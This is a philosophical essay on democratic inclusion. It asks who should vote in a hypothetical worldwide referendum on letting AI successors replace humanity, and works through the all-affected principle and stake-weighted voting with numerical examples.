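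This is probably the best defence of an adults-only vote, but it depends on which adults have children. If most children belong to adults who already oppose R, the children don't change the count, because their parents have no second vote to cast for them. Orphans and children whose parents ignore their interests have nobody to vote on their behalf. Some reformers would therefore give parents an extra vote for each child, and others would give older people's votes less weight. Either change would abandon the simple rule that each living adult gets one equal vote.

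The people best placed to demand an explanation for a vote for R would be today's children in fifty years' time, when most of the adults who voted would be dead. This weakens the argument that we should rely on adults because they can answer for what they do.

### Are future people subject to the decision too?

Most laws have no expiry date and apply to whoever later comes within their scope. As Goodin and Arrhenius word it, the all-subjected principle gives a vote to everyone who would be subject to a law if it passed. They observe that who gets a vote depends heavily on how soon and how certainly people must become subject to the law.
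Counting only those subject to it at once would deny even a seventeen-year-old boy a vote on military registration, while counting everyone with some chance of eventually being subject to it would make the electorate enormous.

In the referendum, the all-subjected principle oddly gives future people a complaint only about C, the option under which they get to live. R's ban on having children would, if it worked, bind almost nobody who isn't already alive, because hardly anyone else would be born. C forbids anyone ever to make the AI successors, and that rule would bind all 100 billion future humans, at least until they repealed it. Present voters might reply that C's ban is for future people's own good, because it keeps them from throwing away their world. That would be paternalism, though fairly mild if future people could lift the ban whenever they liked. People more often complain on behalf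 of the unborn that R would deprive them of life, but that complaint has nothing to do with being subject to a rule.

### Whom do today's demands for consent include?

Outside philosophy, critics of the AI companies already demand that they get the public's consent before developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In Rost's summary, prominent researchers have argued that developing it without explicit "humanity-wide consent" would be an impermissible imposition. He cites two books from 2025, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But humanity includes 2 billion children, and the youngest cannot consent to anything. If only those who can consent need to be asked, humanity-wide consent means the consent of adults and perhaps teenagers.

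Rost also mentions the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The statement had more than 133,000 signatures when he wrote. A petition can show that many people care, but it includes only supporters who sign it, so it cannot show what everyone else thinks.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece that calls the companies' conduct a form of tyranny, makes a more openly democratic demand. In 2016 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of a plan to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, and the piece complains that this never happened. It argues that people of every nation, religion, race, sex and class, among other groups, should take part in designing the technology from the start, because superintelligence would affect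 everyone everywhere. That reason would also apply to children, though the list of groups doesn't mention age.

Truthdig also predicts that the public would probably vote to end the building of ever more powerful AI, but the surveys it cites are about other questions. In a 2026 Pew Research Center study, half of American adults said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 10 per cent said the reverse, and about 40 per cent gave neither answer. The jobs website Glassdoor found that 81 per cent of American employees had a favourable opinion of AI in 2019. In its latest survey, 43 per cent had a favourable opinion and 53 per cent a negative one. Neither survey comes close to predicting a vote on R and C, because someone can dislike AI at work and still want it to cure diseases, or enjoy using it and be horrified by the idea of replacement.

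The two surveys also leave out most of the people with a claim to vote. Pew's figures cover adults in one country, less than a twentieth of the world's adults, and Glassdoor's leave out Americans without a job. A worldwide poll that asked adults directly about replacement would be much more informative. But in the invented referendum, even a perfect poll of that kind would put R ahead, because it would leave out the children.

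## Who counts as affected by humanity's replacement?

Under the all-affected principle, a five-year-old would have a say in replacement because it would leave her to grow old in an emptying world, whether or not a ban on having children binds her. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces the principle to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Replacement would touch everyone alive, so the maxim seems to fit it well. But modern supporters of the principle disagree about what counts as touching someone and whether approval means a vote.

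### What affected people would get

Arrhenius collects the best-known versions, including one from 1971 by the philosopher Carl Cohen.

| Version | Who takes part | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl | everyone affected by a government's decisions | a right to participate in that government |
| Cohen | everyone affected by a decision | "some part" in it, in a perfect democracy |
| Whelan | everyone affected by a particular law, policy or decision | "a voice in making it" |
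| Goodin | all affected interests | "a say" |
| Arrhenius | everyone relevantly affected | influence, of varying kinds and degrees |

Dahl's wording would let people take part in a government as a whole, while Whelan's would let them take part in one decision at a time. Goodin refers to interests instead of people, which makes it easier to include babies, since someone else can speak for their interests. Goodin takes a say to mean a vote, and Fung and Gray (2024) report in *The All-Affected Principle* that he would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. They also describe a much weaker "passive" influence, which only obliges decision-makers to review how their choices affect people.

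In the invented referendum, letting children vote and merely hearing them could produce opposite results. If the 2 billion children have votes, C wins. If the adults only listen to them before voting, R still wins unless many adults change their minds. Passive influence requires even less, and a careful official report on what R would do to toddlers might be enough. Lagerspetz thinks that being affected gives people a right to be heard, perhaps through a consultation, an appeal or a lawsuit, but that only the special context of a modern state explains why citizens have equal votes. There is no world state, so on his view it is unclear why anybody, including adults, should have an equal vote on replacement.

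Arrhenius doesn't specify what kind of influence affected people should have, partly because of an example from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. Four men propose to the same woman. Her choice will affect all five, but nobody thinks they should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius replies that the principle doesn't require a vote. The woman can have a veto, and the suitors can have the right to plead their case. He adds that individuals might even be dictators over decisions that concern their own human rights.

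This is a good answer to Nozick, but it creates a difficulty for R. If choosing a husband is up to the woman, then having a child is surely up to her and her partner, and a ban on children would be wrong however many people voted for it. R could then come about only if everyone who wanted children freely decided not to have them. A successionist could reply that personal choices lose their protection when enough depends on them, as when a state quarantines people during an epidemic. To settle this, Arrhenius would need a theory of which interests count and how much influence each should give a person, and he says much of that theory has yet to be developed.

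### Affected by which decision?

Miller finds neither of the standard principles satisfactory, and he thinks the all-affected principle is also circular. Arrhenius quotes this objection from an earlier article by Miller. Suppose group X must choose between a policy that would harm group Y and one that would leave Y alone. If people are affected only when a decision makes them better or worse off than they are now, Y's right to vote depends on which policy wins.

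The same thing would happen in the referendum, where officials would have to know the result before they could draw up the electoral roll. Option C mostly leaves living people as they are, so if it won, the decision would have affected almost nobody, and almost nobody would have been entitled to vote. If R won, everyone would have been entitled to vote.

Arrhenius avoids this circularity by comparing the options with each other rather than with the present. Suppose the first policy is worth 10 units to X and -10 to Y, and the second is worth 5 to X and 0 to Y. Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy wins. Similarly, each child in the referendum has 5 units at stake before anyone has voted. All 8 billion living people have something at stake, and officials could list them before the vote.

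Lagerspetz thinks it is clear that only harm can give someone a right to take part. On this view, the result can also depend on which outcome we treat as normal. If we treat continuation as normal, R harms 2.5 billion adults and 2 billion children, and C harms nobody. Only the people R harms would vote, and C would win unanimously. But suppose births had already stopped and people had come to treat R as normal. Then the only living people harmed by a return to C would be the 3.5 billion adults who prefer R, and R would win unanimously.

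Bengtson argues that people who stand to gain from a decision also have a claim to be included in it. One reason to include people is to let them protect their interests, and a wealthy man has an interest in getting a tax cut as well as in avoiding a tax rise. Another reason is self-government. If well-off people ban smoking for the good of poorer people, and treat the poorer people's own wishes as just one consideration among many, the ban may benefit the poor but they are not governing themselves. Both reasons apply to replacement, so the adults who would be better off under R should keep their votes.

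Comparing the options doesn't settle who should write them. If a ballot offers only R and C, nobody can vote for sharing the world with AI successors. Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) took the principle much further and included everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Lagerspetz explains the reasoning by pointing out that someone could always spend a dollar on something else. A city could spend its rubbish budget on mosquito nets abroad, so people who need nets have an interest in how the city collects its rubbish. Goodin accepts the conclusion that nearly everybody should ideally have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admits that this is impractical and that real institutions could only approximate it.

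Goodin's step adds billions of people to the electorate for most decisions, but it adds no living person for replacement, because everyone alive already has something at stake. It does add limitless possible beings, such as the descendants people would have under a compromise that nobody has proposed, and every kind of AI successor that someone might design. Even if beings whose existence depends on a result can have a claim to vote on it, these would not exist under either option on the ballot. Arrhenius would leave them out, because he counts only interests that are actually at stake in the choice people face, or else adjusts influence to the probability that they are. That keeps the electorate manageable, but it gives nobody a say over what goes on the ballot. Some contributors to Fung and Gray's book think the principle should also cover the power to decide that.

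In *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, Hultin Rosenberg (2020) seeks a position between the two readings. He thinks a state's demos should include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions it has the legal authority and capacity to take. This resolves the mosquito net case if the law forbids the city to spend its rubbish budget abroad. If a treaty authorized a world body to hold the referendum, and the body could carry out the result, its demos would include all living people. An end to births would foreseeably affect all of them, even though nobody can predict in detail what AI successors would be like.

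The test gives odder results when a single country could build the successors. Everyone in the world would then belong to that country's demos. If the test is taken literally, they would belong for all purposes, so a farmer on another continent would have a vote on the country's schools, because membership depends on what the state could do and not on what it is doing today. When the state lacks legal authority, the test leaves out too many people instead. No existing law authorises anyone to end the human line, so a state that set out to do it illegally would not owe outsiders a vote, however capable it was. Hultin Rosenberg could say that people should stop an illegal replacement, not vote on it. That is reasonable, but it means his test works best for decisions whose legality is already settled.

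### Is it nosy to care about the future of humanity?

The principle also needs some limit on which interests count. *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) asks whether it should recognise every interest or only especially significant ones. Warren chooses two, self-determination and self-development, which roughly means being able to govern your own life and to make something of it. A ban on having children interferes with the first. A more comfortable old age may not matter much to either. If so, the comforts that lead many adults to prefer R would not give them a say, but the ban still would, because it applies to them too. Lagerspetz warns that whoever draws up such a list may end up paternalistically telling people that what they care about isn't really in their interest.

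Without a limit, however, the principle would give people power over their neighbours' private lives. Arrhenius imagines someone so disgusted by what other people read, or do in bed, that his own well-being is seriously affected. That person still shouldn't have a say in what the others do. Philosophers call wishes about other people's private lives nosy preferences. The distress may be real, so a theory of well-being might have to count it, even though a theory of democratic inclusion should not.

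Many people would vote on replacement because of wishes that have little to do with their own lives. Someone might want humanity to continue long after her death, and a successionist might want AI minds to flourish long after his. There is a fairly good argument that the first wish is nosy, because humanity continues only if other people have children. An aunt may be sad that her niece doesn't want children, but that gives her no power over the niece. If everyone made the niece's choice, humanity would end through decisions each person was entitled to make, and the aunt would have nothing to vote on.

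But R takes the choice away from the niece by forbidding her to have children, and anyone who opposes the ban wants other people to be left alone, which is hardly nosy. C doesn't force anyone to become a parent. The successionist's wish is more like the disgusted neighbour's, because under R it comes true only if strangers obey a rule about their own families. C also forbids something, namely making AI successors, but building machines that will inherit the world is much less private than reading a novel. If people stopped having children without any ban, the positions would be almost reversed, because those who wanted humanity to continue would have to put pressure on people who didn't want children.

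Lagerspetz suggests another way to defend such wishes, though he applies it only to states. Citizens who will never be soldiers still have an interest in how their country treats the soldiers it drafts, because the government acts in their name. Ending the human line would presumably be done in humanity's name, so every human might have an interest in it as a member of the species. But a religious fundamentalist could say much the same about his neighbour's love life, which he thinks disgraces the nation. A sensible rule would probably count a wish only if it concerns a public matter and can come true without control over private lives. Wanting humanity to continue meets both conditions in this referendum. Wanting AI minds to flourish meets the first but not the second as long as R depends on a ban.

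If each voter has one vote, a living person would rarely lose theirs because one interest failed the test, since nearly everyone has some other interest in the result. A strict rule could still change which option wins. Suppose it excluded every adult whose only loss under R concerned their wishes about other people's children, including hopes for grandchildren. With the children voting, C leads by 4.5 billion to 3.5 billion, so R would win if the rule excluded more than 1 billion of C's adult supporters. Adults who prefer R because they want a comfortable old age would keep their votes. A rule meant to stop people from meddling in others' lives would then favour people who care only about themselves, which is a good reason to apply it narrowly.

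### The dead

A very ill woman of ninety may care about what happens after her death as much as a man who died last year cared about what would happen after his. If her wish counts, it is hard to see why his should not. Bengtson (2020) argues in *Dead People and the All-Affected Principle* that the principle includes the dead because they can be harmed or legally affected, which is enough for a claim. He gives the example of Steve Jobs, who received 141 patents after he died. A change in patent law could affect the rights Jobs acquired, so under this principle he would have a claim to be included in the decision.

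Replacement would affect the dead mainly through the projects they left behind. Someone who spent forty years on a dictionary of a dying language, or who endowed a library, needed others to use it. Those users need not be human, and AI successors might look after the dictionary better than we would. People who devoted their lives to a family or a religion would probably lose almost everything under R, but a mathematician might lose nothing, so we can't assume that the interests of all the dead favor C.

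Bengtson thinks we already act for the dead when we carry out their wills, and suggests that a will could include voting instructions for a trustee to follow. Hardly any of the dead left instructions about replacement, so a trustee would have to guess from how they lived. Bengtson also suggests giving one third of a legislature the right to delay a bill that seriously conflicts with the wishes of the dead, or to demand a referendum on it. Since replacement is already being put to a referendum, only the right to delay would add anything, and delay would be useful before a change that nobody can undo.

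Giving the dead equal votes would be a much bigger step, because far more people have died than are alive now. R's lead among living adults is only 1 billion, so a small minority of the dead could reverse the result. Lagerspetz avoids this by limiting the principle to people who can act politically. Bengtson replies that the dead once could, and gives the example of someone who posts a ballot and dies a week before the election. Most of us would be reluctant to throw that ballot away. But this voter took part in the election while she was alive, unlike people who died centuries ago. The example supports counting people who die between voting and the count, but gives much weaker support for counting everyone else who has died.

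Bengtson is drawing out what the principle implies, not proposing that the dead vote, and he rejects the principle for other reasons. Its supporters could deny that the interests of the dead are relevant. They could also accept the implication and give the dead a little influence, such as a hearing where somebody explains what earlier generations hoped for. That would easily fit Arrhenius's version of the principle, and it would not let the dead outvote the living.

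### Animals

Nozick also has an example about Thidwick, a moose in a children's story who lets other animals live in his antlers. Nozick asks whether Thidwick must obey if they vote against his crossing a lake to find more food. He expects us to say no, but Arrhenius is less sure. Arrhenius thinks that if the animals were conscious and mentally competent, and the crossing were a matter of life and death for them but only of greener grass for Thidwick, they should have a vote and perhaps even a veto.

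Animals can't understand a ballot question, but Arrhenius lists them with children and future generations as beings whom a proxy could represent. Lagerspetz limits his version to competent adults, which excludes animals, and acknowledges that he is sweeping the controversy aside. It is harder to determine whether an existing AI system has any interests to represent than whether a pig does.

Nobody knows which option would be better for animals. Under R, people would gradually stop farming, hunting and keeping pets, but wild animals would then depend on how AI successors used the land. Most animals alive on the day of the vote also have a weaker claim to count as affected, because R would take decades to change much and most farm animals live for a few years at most. A parrot or a tortoise might live to see the difference. Nearly all the other animals that replacement would affect have not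 been born yet, and which of them are ever born may depend on the result.

### Does the principle include too many people to be usable?

Critics often say the principle is unworkable. Whelan complained that it would require a different set of voters for every decision. Fung and Gray recount that Dahl thought the tendency to match decisions to the people they affect helped explain why the New York area had 1,467 separate political bodies, and why the citizens of Fridley, Minnesota, lived under eleven layers of government. Arrhenius agrees that nobody could apply the principle afresh to every decision. He treats it as an ideal for judging the procedures we do use, and points out that we can tell who is tall without measuring people exactly. The problem doesn't arise for replacement anyway, because it is a single decision and needs only one electoral roll.

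Whelan's deeper objection was the regress, since people would apparently have to vote first on who is affected. Arrhenius replies that this is a question for evidence and argument, not a vote. The evidence is easy to assess for living people but not for animals and the dead, and somebody would still have to decide whether to include them on the electoral roll. Arrhenius's reply implies that there is a right answer, but it doesn't settle whose answer officials should follow.

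He also raises a regress himself. If your vote might settle the referendum, it affects me, so perhaps I should have some influence over your vote, and others should have some influence over mine. He tests this with three people, two of whom gain 1 unit from option A while the third gains 1 unit from option B. Suppose they hold an extra vote on how the first person should vote. Each of them still has 1 unit at stake, so each should have the same influence as before, and the extra vote merely repeats the original one.

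The remaining worry is that unaffected voters could far outnumber affected ones. Goodin thinks including them does no harm, because people with nothing at stake vote randomly and their votes cancel out. Lagerspetz imagines 1,000 affected people voting alongside 1 million unaffected ones, and objects that real people also vote from prejudice and nosy preferences. Even random votes would not cancel exactly. If the affected voters split 600 to 400, a million random votes would reverse their decision about 40% of the time.

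This is much less of a problem when a decision affects everyone. Fung and Gray begin with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Under the all-affected principle everyone in the world should have a say, which seems like common sense here. The same is true of replacement. A worldwide electorate would be absurd for rubbish collection, where most voters have nothing at stake, but all 8 billion living people have something at stake in replacement.

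One remaining objection, which Warren discusses, is that each person's say shrinks as the electorate grows, until it is practically worthless. One vote among 8 billion is very close to that, although it still matters whether a whole group is included. A second difficulty is that a vote of the full electorate may be impossible, for example if a third of the world's governments refused to hold the poll. Lagerspetz argues that a smaller vote isn't automatically the next best option, because there is no agreed way to measure how close it comes to the ideal. If most of the missing voters would have chosen C, a vote in the remaining countries could be worse than no vote.

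The objection also regains much of its force with smaller decisions that might lead to replacement. Licensing a new AI model, for example, might make replacement very slightly more likely. On Goodin's reading, the whole world should vote on each licence, which nobody could organise. If Arrhenius adjusted people's influence to their probability of being affected, they would have almost none over any single licence. But 10,000 steps, each adding 1 in 20,000 to the chance of replacement, would together add 50 percentage points. To give people a real say, someone would have to treat those steps as a single decision and hold the vote before most of them had been taken.

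## Should those with more at stake have more votes?

All 8 billion living people have something at stake in replacement, but not the same amount. In the invented referendum, each child would lose five times as much under R as each of R's adult supporters would gain. Giving everyone one vote ignores that difference. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose a proportionality principle: "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". Stakes include far more than money, but feeling strongly about an issue doesn't entitle anyone to extra power.

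Weighting votes in this way reverses the adults-only result. The 3.5 billion adults who prefer R have 1 unit each at stake, so their votes total 3.5 billion units. The 2.5 billion who prefer C have 4 units each, for a total of 10 billion, so C wins with about 74 per cent. If the children take part, C's total rises to 20 billion and its share to about 85 per cent. C therefore wins whether or not the children vote, whereas with one vote each the result depended on including them. For R to win the weighted adults-only count, its supporters would have to gain nearly 3 units each instead of 1.

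The principle also settles who belongs to the demos, because anyone with a stake should have some power and anyone without one should have none. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that every election so far has used unequal weights, usually equal ones for members and zero for outsiders. An adults-only referendum is therefore already a weighted vote, in which each adult has a weight of 1 and each child a weight of 0. Even members often have unequal weights. *Should Old Age Votes be Granted Less Weight?* (Gosseries 2022), a chapter of Bowman's volume, gives the example of the 2019 European elections. Each Maltese member of the European Parliament represented about 80,000 inhabitants and each German member more than 850,000, so a Maltese vote counted for roughly ten times as much as a German one.

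Because a stake is a net difference, the rule can exclude people whose lives would change a great deal if AI replaced humanity. Suppose a woman would gain 3 units from better care in old age and lose 3 because she would never have the grandchildren she hoped for. Her stake is zero, so she gets no vote. In one way this does her no harm, since neither option serves her interests better. But she might reasonably want a say in something that would change her life so much, and most versions of the all-affected principle would give her one.

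Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend their principle partly as a matter of equal respect. They accept the common view that one vote each shows equal respect when stakes are roughly equal, as they probably are in a general election. When stakes differ widely, they think equal votes are disrespectful, because "greater stakes will be buried under lesser stakes" and people with a lot to lose must obey people who have hardly anything to lose. The adults-only vote for R is a good example.

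Brighouse and Fleurbaey also appeal to autonomy. They argue that people govern themselves most fully when they alone decide what concerns only them, and that when a decision concerns many people, those with the most at stake should have the most power. They see human rights as the extreme case of this principle. Nobody else has a stake in what you believe, so you should have all the power over it. The argument is more persuasive for a village than for the species, because weighting would raise a child's share of the total vote from one part in 8 billion to about one part in 4.7 billion, and neither share gives her any real control over her life.

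Their third ground is that weighted votes lead to better results, which they support with a theorem.

### The theorem

Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x, and I(y) how well they fare under option y. A function f converts these levels into scores for officials to add up. It is increasing, so a better life always scores higher, and concave, so each further unit adds no more than the one before. A concave f can therefore give priority to people who are badly off. In a vote between x and y, each person's voting weight is |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, the difference between their two scores. Under the weighted majority rule, the option whose supporters have the larger total weight wins. According to the theorem, if everyone votes for the option that serves their own interests better, this rule ranks the options by the sum of f(I) over all voters.

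The proof takes four steps:

1. Someone who does better under x votes for x. Her weight is f(I(x)) − f(I(y)), which is exactly what she gains if x wins.
2. Someone who does better under y votes for y. His weight is f(I(y)) − f(I(x)), which is exactly what he loses if x wins. Anyone who does equally well under both has a weight of zero.
3. So x wins when the total gains from x are greater than the total losses.
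4. That happens exactly when the sum of f(I(x)) over everybody is greater than the sum of f(I(y)).

The referendum results above use the simplest case, f(I) = I, in which a unit counts the same whoever receives it. Each side's voting weight is therefore the total its members stand to gain or lose.

Other choices of f can change the winner. Suppose f is the square root and the adults who prefer R are poor, with lives worth 1 under C and 2 under R. Everyone else has a life worth 25 under C, which would fall under R to 21 for adults and 20 for children. Each supporter of R then has a weight of about 0.41, each adult opponent 0.42 and each child 0.53. A gain of 1 for a poor person counts for almost as much as a loss of 4 for a rich one. R wins among adults by 1.45 billion to 1.04 billion, but C wins by 2.10 billion to 1.45 billion if the children vote. Because the weights are so nearly equal,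 the result again depends on whether children are included.

The theorem also removes some well-known voting paradoxes. Suppose the ballot included a third option, sharing the world with AI successors, and the voters formed three blocs of equal size with the following interests.

| | Sharing | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bloc | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Second bloc | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Third bloc | 1 | 3 | 2 |
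| Total | 13 | 12 | 5 |

With one vote each, R beats sharing, sharing beats C, and C beats R, so the majority preferences form a cycle. With weighted votes, sharing beats C by 3 to 2 and R by 10 to 2, while C beats R by 10 to 3. This ranking follows the order of the totals, so it can't form a cycle. The second bloc has a weight of 9 or 10 whenever R is one of the two options, but only 1 in a choice between sharing and C. For this reason Brighouse and Fleurbaey insist on measuring stakes separately for each pair of options.

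They admit that their result does little more than illustrate what economists already knew, that such paradoxes can disappear once we can compare one person's gains with another's losses. The theorem proves that weighted voting selects the option with the highest total, but not that this option is best. Someone who thinks that no number of small gains could justify a great loss to one person has no reason to be persuaded by it.

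Another contributor to Bowman's volume, Katharina Berndt Rasmussen, gives a reason for weighted votes that doesn't depend on caring about totals. She starts from a 1969 argument by the political scientist Douglas Rae. Rae imagined someone who wants to get his way as often as possible and is choosing a voting rule for a long run of future decisions, without knowing what they will be about. Requiring unanimous support would block too many policies he likes, while requiring only one supporter would let through too many he dislikes. Rae showed that simple majority rule does best. Berndt Rasmussen replies that people care more about getting their way when more is at stake. If the chooser treats each unit of his stakes as a separate voter, Rae's reasoning leads to a majority of stakes instead of a majority of people.

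This works well for a long series of decisions, because someone with little at stake today will have more at stake another time, but replacement would happen only once. A person who had an equal chance of being any of the 8 billion people alive would lose about 2 units from R on average, so she might choose the weighted rule. An adult who already knows that she would gain from R has no selfish reason to agree to that rule.

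### Why would anyone still need to vote?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even if officials could measure everyone's stakes, they could not find the winner by adding them up, because a stake shows how much a decision matters to someone but not which option they prefer. A government planning a sea wall knows that people on the shore have more at stake than people inland. It may not know whether they would rather have the protection or keep their view, so it has to ask them.

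The reply is reasonable for rough categories. Officials might guess that a woman of twenty-five has more at stake in replacement than a man of ninety-five without knowing which option she prefers. The reply is less convincing for more exact measurements. To find out that someone has 4 units at stake, rather than 3 or 5, officials would have to learn what she expects to lose, and would then know how she ought to vote. The table for the invented referendum gives both the size and the direction of the stakes, so officials could calculate that C wins without holding a vote.

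The vote also depends on people voting for their own interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey aren't worried about people who vote for the common good instead, because they expect such voters to mostly strengthen the better option. That is plausible when people roughly agree on what the common good is, but in this referendum they don't. An adult who agrees with Shiller might vote for R even though she would lose 4 units, and the weight she received to protect her own interests would then count against them. If about 813 million of the 2.5 billion adults who lose from R did the same, the adults-only vote would be tied.

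### What is at stake in replacement?

Years of life are probably the easiest thing to measure, but they differ little between the options, since nobody dies early under R. AI successors might develop medicine that lets people live longer. But C forbids only those successors, so treatments that more ordinary AI systems could discover would be available under both options and don't count toward anyone's stake. The same is true of domestic help, entertainment and most of the other comforts that people hope to get from AI.

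The chance to have children is a much clearer difference, because R takes it away from everyone young enough to have them. This matters most to people who want children, though some who don't want them at twenty do by thirty-five. Everyone who is young today, including those who never wanted children, would also lose the company of younger people in old age.

The hardest part to measure is what people's projects are worth if no humans come after them. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler used "afterlife" to mean the life of other people after our own deaths. He considered a world in which humanity has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, and everyone lives out a natural life, much as under R. Scheffler thought that many people would lose confidence in the value of what they were doing. Cancer research is an obvious example, but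 he suspected that the loss would spread to activities with no clear connection to the future. If he was right, some adults who expect to gain from R have overestimated how much they would enjoy a comfortable old age.

Scheffler's argument depends on a guess about how people would feel, and some would no doubt carry on happily. His infertile world also has no successors, whereas R has many. A composer might be content with AI listeners, but a doctor seeking a treatment for a human disease could not pass the work on to AIs in the same way, because there would be no patients.

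The breakdown below is one of many ways these parts could add up to the totals in the invented referendum. A plus sign means a gain from R.

| Group | Benefits from AI | Children and younger company | Projects that need human successors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults better off under R | +3 | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| Adults better off under C | +1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Children | +3 | −5 | −3 | −5 |

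If everything counts, C wins by 20 billion to 3.5 billion, as before. If officials decide that a person's interests end with their life, what happens to their projects afterwards is not part of their stake, and the last column of losses disappears. Each supporter of R then has 3 units at stake, each adult opponent 1 and each child 2, and R wins by 10.5 billion to 6.5 billion. If officials count only the loss of children and younger company, R's supporters have no stake and no vote, so C wins unopposed. If officials count only benefits from AI, everyone has an interest in R. People would presumably go on voting for what they cared about, but R would still win, by 10.5 billion to 8.5 billion.

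So weighting makes the dispute about who votes less important, but it creates a new dispute about what counts as an interest. Scheffler's argument gives some support to counting projects, because it concerns how people's lives would go while they are still alive. A strict rule against counting anything that happens after people die would miss this. But it would be hard to say how many units a loss of confidence is worth, and the winner in this example depends on the answer.

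Somebody would have to choose how to measure stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the measure should come from a theory of justice, since any other would sometimes make democracy work against justice. They favour a liberal egalitarian theory, which gives great importance to people's control over their own lives. Arrhenius is less sure that a theory of justice can supply the measure as it stands, because nosy preferences, which are about how other people live, can affect people's welfare without giving them a claim to a say.

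People could report their own stakes instead. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that what is good for people depends largely on their own view of what matters. They also observe that once the weights are fixed, nobody has a reason to vote insincerely under the weighted majority rule. But while the weights are being set, anyone who knows that a larger stake means a heavier vote has a reason to exaggerate. A supporter of R could claim that R would save his life, and an opponent could claim that she had always wanted nine children.

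Voting on the measure would not help either. If projects count, C's supporters have most of the voting weight and would vote to keep counting them. If projects don't count, R's supporters have most of it and would vote to keep excluding them. The same problem arises with membership, since each electorate would vote to keep its existing members.

### Rival ways to weight votes

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, agree that votes should vary with stakes but want to keep social justice out of the calculation. Under their Independent Proportionality Criterion, the weight of your vote on a decision depends only on how much it affects your interests compared with other people's. It doesn't depend on how well off you already are or how many votes you have elsewhere.

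Angell and Huseby illustrate the advantage of weighted votes with three people and three proposals. Each person badly wants one of the proposals to pass and is slightly against the other two. With one vote each, all three proposals fail by two votes to one. With weighted votes, all three pass if each person's strong interest outweighs the other two people's weak ones, and everyone has more control over what matters most in their own life. Angell and Huseby base their criterion on this kind of autonomy, but they would not sacrifice some people's vital interests to give others more of it, because that would violate equal moral worth.

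When f(I) = I, Angell and Huseby's criterion and Brighouse and Fleurbaey's both give C a clear win in the referendum. The criteria differ when f favours the worse off, as in the square-root example, where a poor person's small gain had nearly the same weight as a rich person's much larger loss. Angell and Huseby think that favouring the worse off in this way confuses how much a decision affects someone with how unjust their position is. They also think it lets a single theory of justice settle the weights before people can vote on which theory they accept.

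That last complaint is strong, because people disagree about justice at least as much as about AI. But it partly applies to Angell and Huseby too. They would exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others, and they think autonomy matters more for those who have little of it. Applying either idea to 8 billion people would take a lot of moral theory, and that theory would settle some of the weights before the vote.

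Another of their objections seems mistaken. They imagine two equally well-off people, one hugely affected by a decision and the other barely affected, and claim that Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have to give them equal votes. But the formula in the theorem measures how far each person's position would change, so it gives the hugely affected person a much heavier vote.

Their worry about outcomes is more serious. A disadvantaged voter with extra weight might support a politician whose policies make him poorer, gain even more weight as a result, and use it to re-elect her. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reply that no voting system protects people from every mistake. If AI replaced humanity, however, voters could not learn from the mistake and correct it at a later election.

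Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed a different scheme in 2014, which Angell and Huseby call the Equal Quantum Criterion. Everyone would get the same total voting power and could divide it among the decisions that affect them. Someone with property in Australia and the United States could vote in both countries, but would cast only part of a vote in each. Goodin and Tanasoca object that giving extra votes to people with more material interests would "fly in the face of the equalizing impulse" behind democracy.

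In the referendum, the scheme would let people show how much they care by choosing how much of their voting power to use. If every adult used all of it, R would win, as it would with one vote each. If C's supporters used all of theirs while R's supporters saved more than two-sevenths of theirs for other decisions, C would win. Officials would not have to measure anybody's stake, which is a great advantage. But even 1 unit may be more than most people have at stake in any ordinary election, so R's supporters might well use all their voting power too.

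Angell and Huseby mainly object that equal voting power is not worth much for its own sake. They imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Each falls in love with someone in Australia and starts to care about Australian border rules. France is more powerful than Sweden, so Albert's French vote already gives him more power over the world than Brita has. To keep their total power equal, Australia would have to give his vote less weight than hers, which seems unfair to Albert because the border rules affect their lives equally.

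Low turnout might give people with more at stake some extra influence without giving them extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that a minority with high stakes can win an ordinary vote if enough of a less concerned majority stay at home. If all of C's adult supporters voted and more than two-sevenths of R's stayed at home, C would win the adults-only referendum with one vote each. Compulsory voting would remove that effect. But relying on low turnout would be risky, since people also stay at home because they are ill, busy or far from a polling station.

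Critics of weighted voting often fear that it would give power to the rich. The owners of AI companies, for example, might have enormous sums at stake in R. Angell and Huseby reply that the amount of money at stake is a poor measure of how strong an interest is. A billionaire who loses half her fortune may lose less well-being than a couple who can never have a child.

Some organisations weight votes by money. Shareholders usually have votes in proportion to their shares, and some blockchains (shared digital ledgers) give users votes in proportion to the coins they commit to the system. In *Swimming with Whales*, Zhang, Schneider and colleagues (2026) point out that a few large holders can completely control such a blockchain's decisions without owning all the coins. A "stake" there means a holding, not an interest in the result, but in both cases a voter's share of the votes can differ from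 their power over the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the example of a voter with one vote and three others with two votes each. She has a seventh of the votes but no power, because any two of the others have a majority, so her vote can never change the result.

They think this matters little in large electorates, where no individual has much power. It matters more for groups that vote together. In the weighted adults-only referendum, R's supporters have about 26 per cent of the weight but get nothing, because C's supporters have the other 74 per cent and win outright. No set of weights can divide a single yes-or-no decision in proportion to people's stakes. A compromise could do so, at least roughly, but it would have to be on the ballot.

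### Would unequal votes be an insult?

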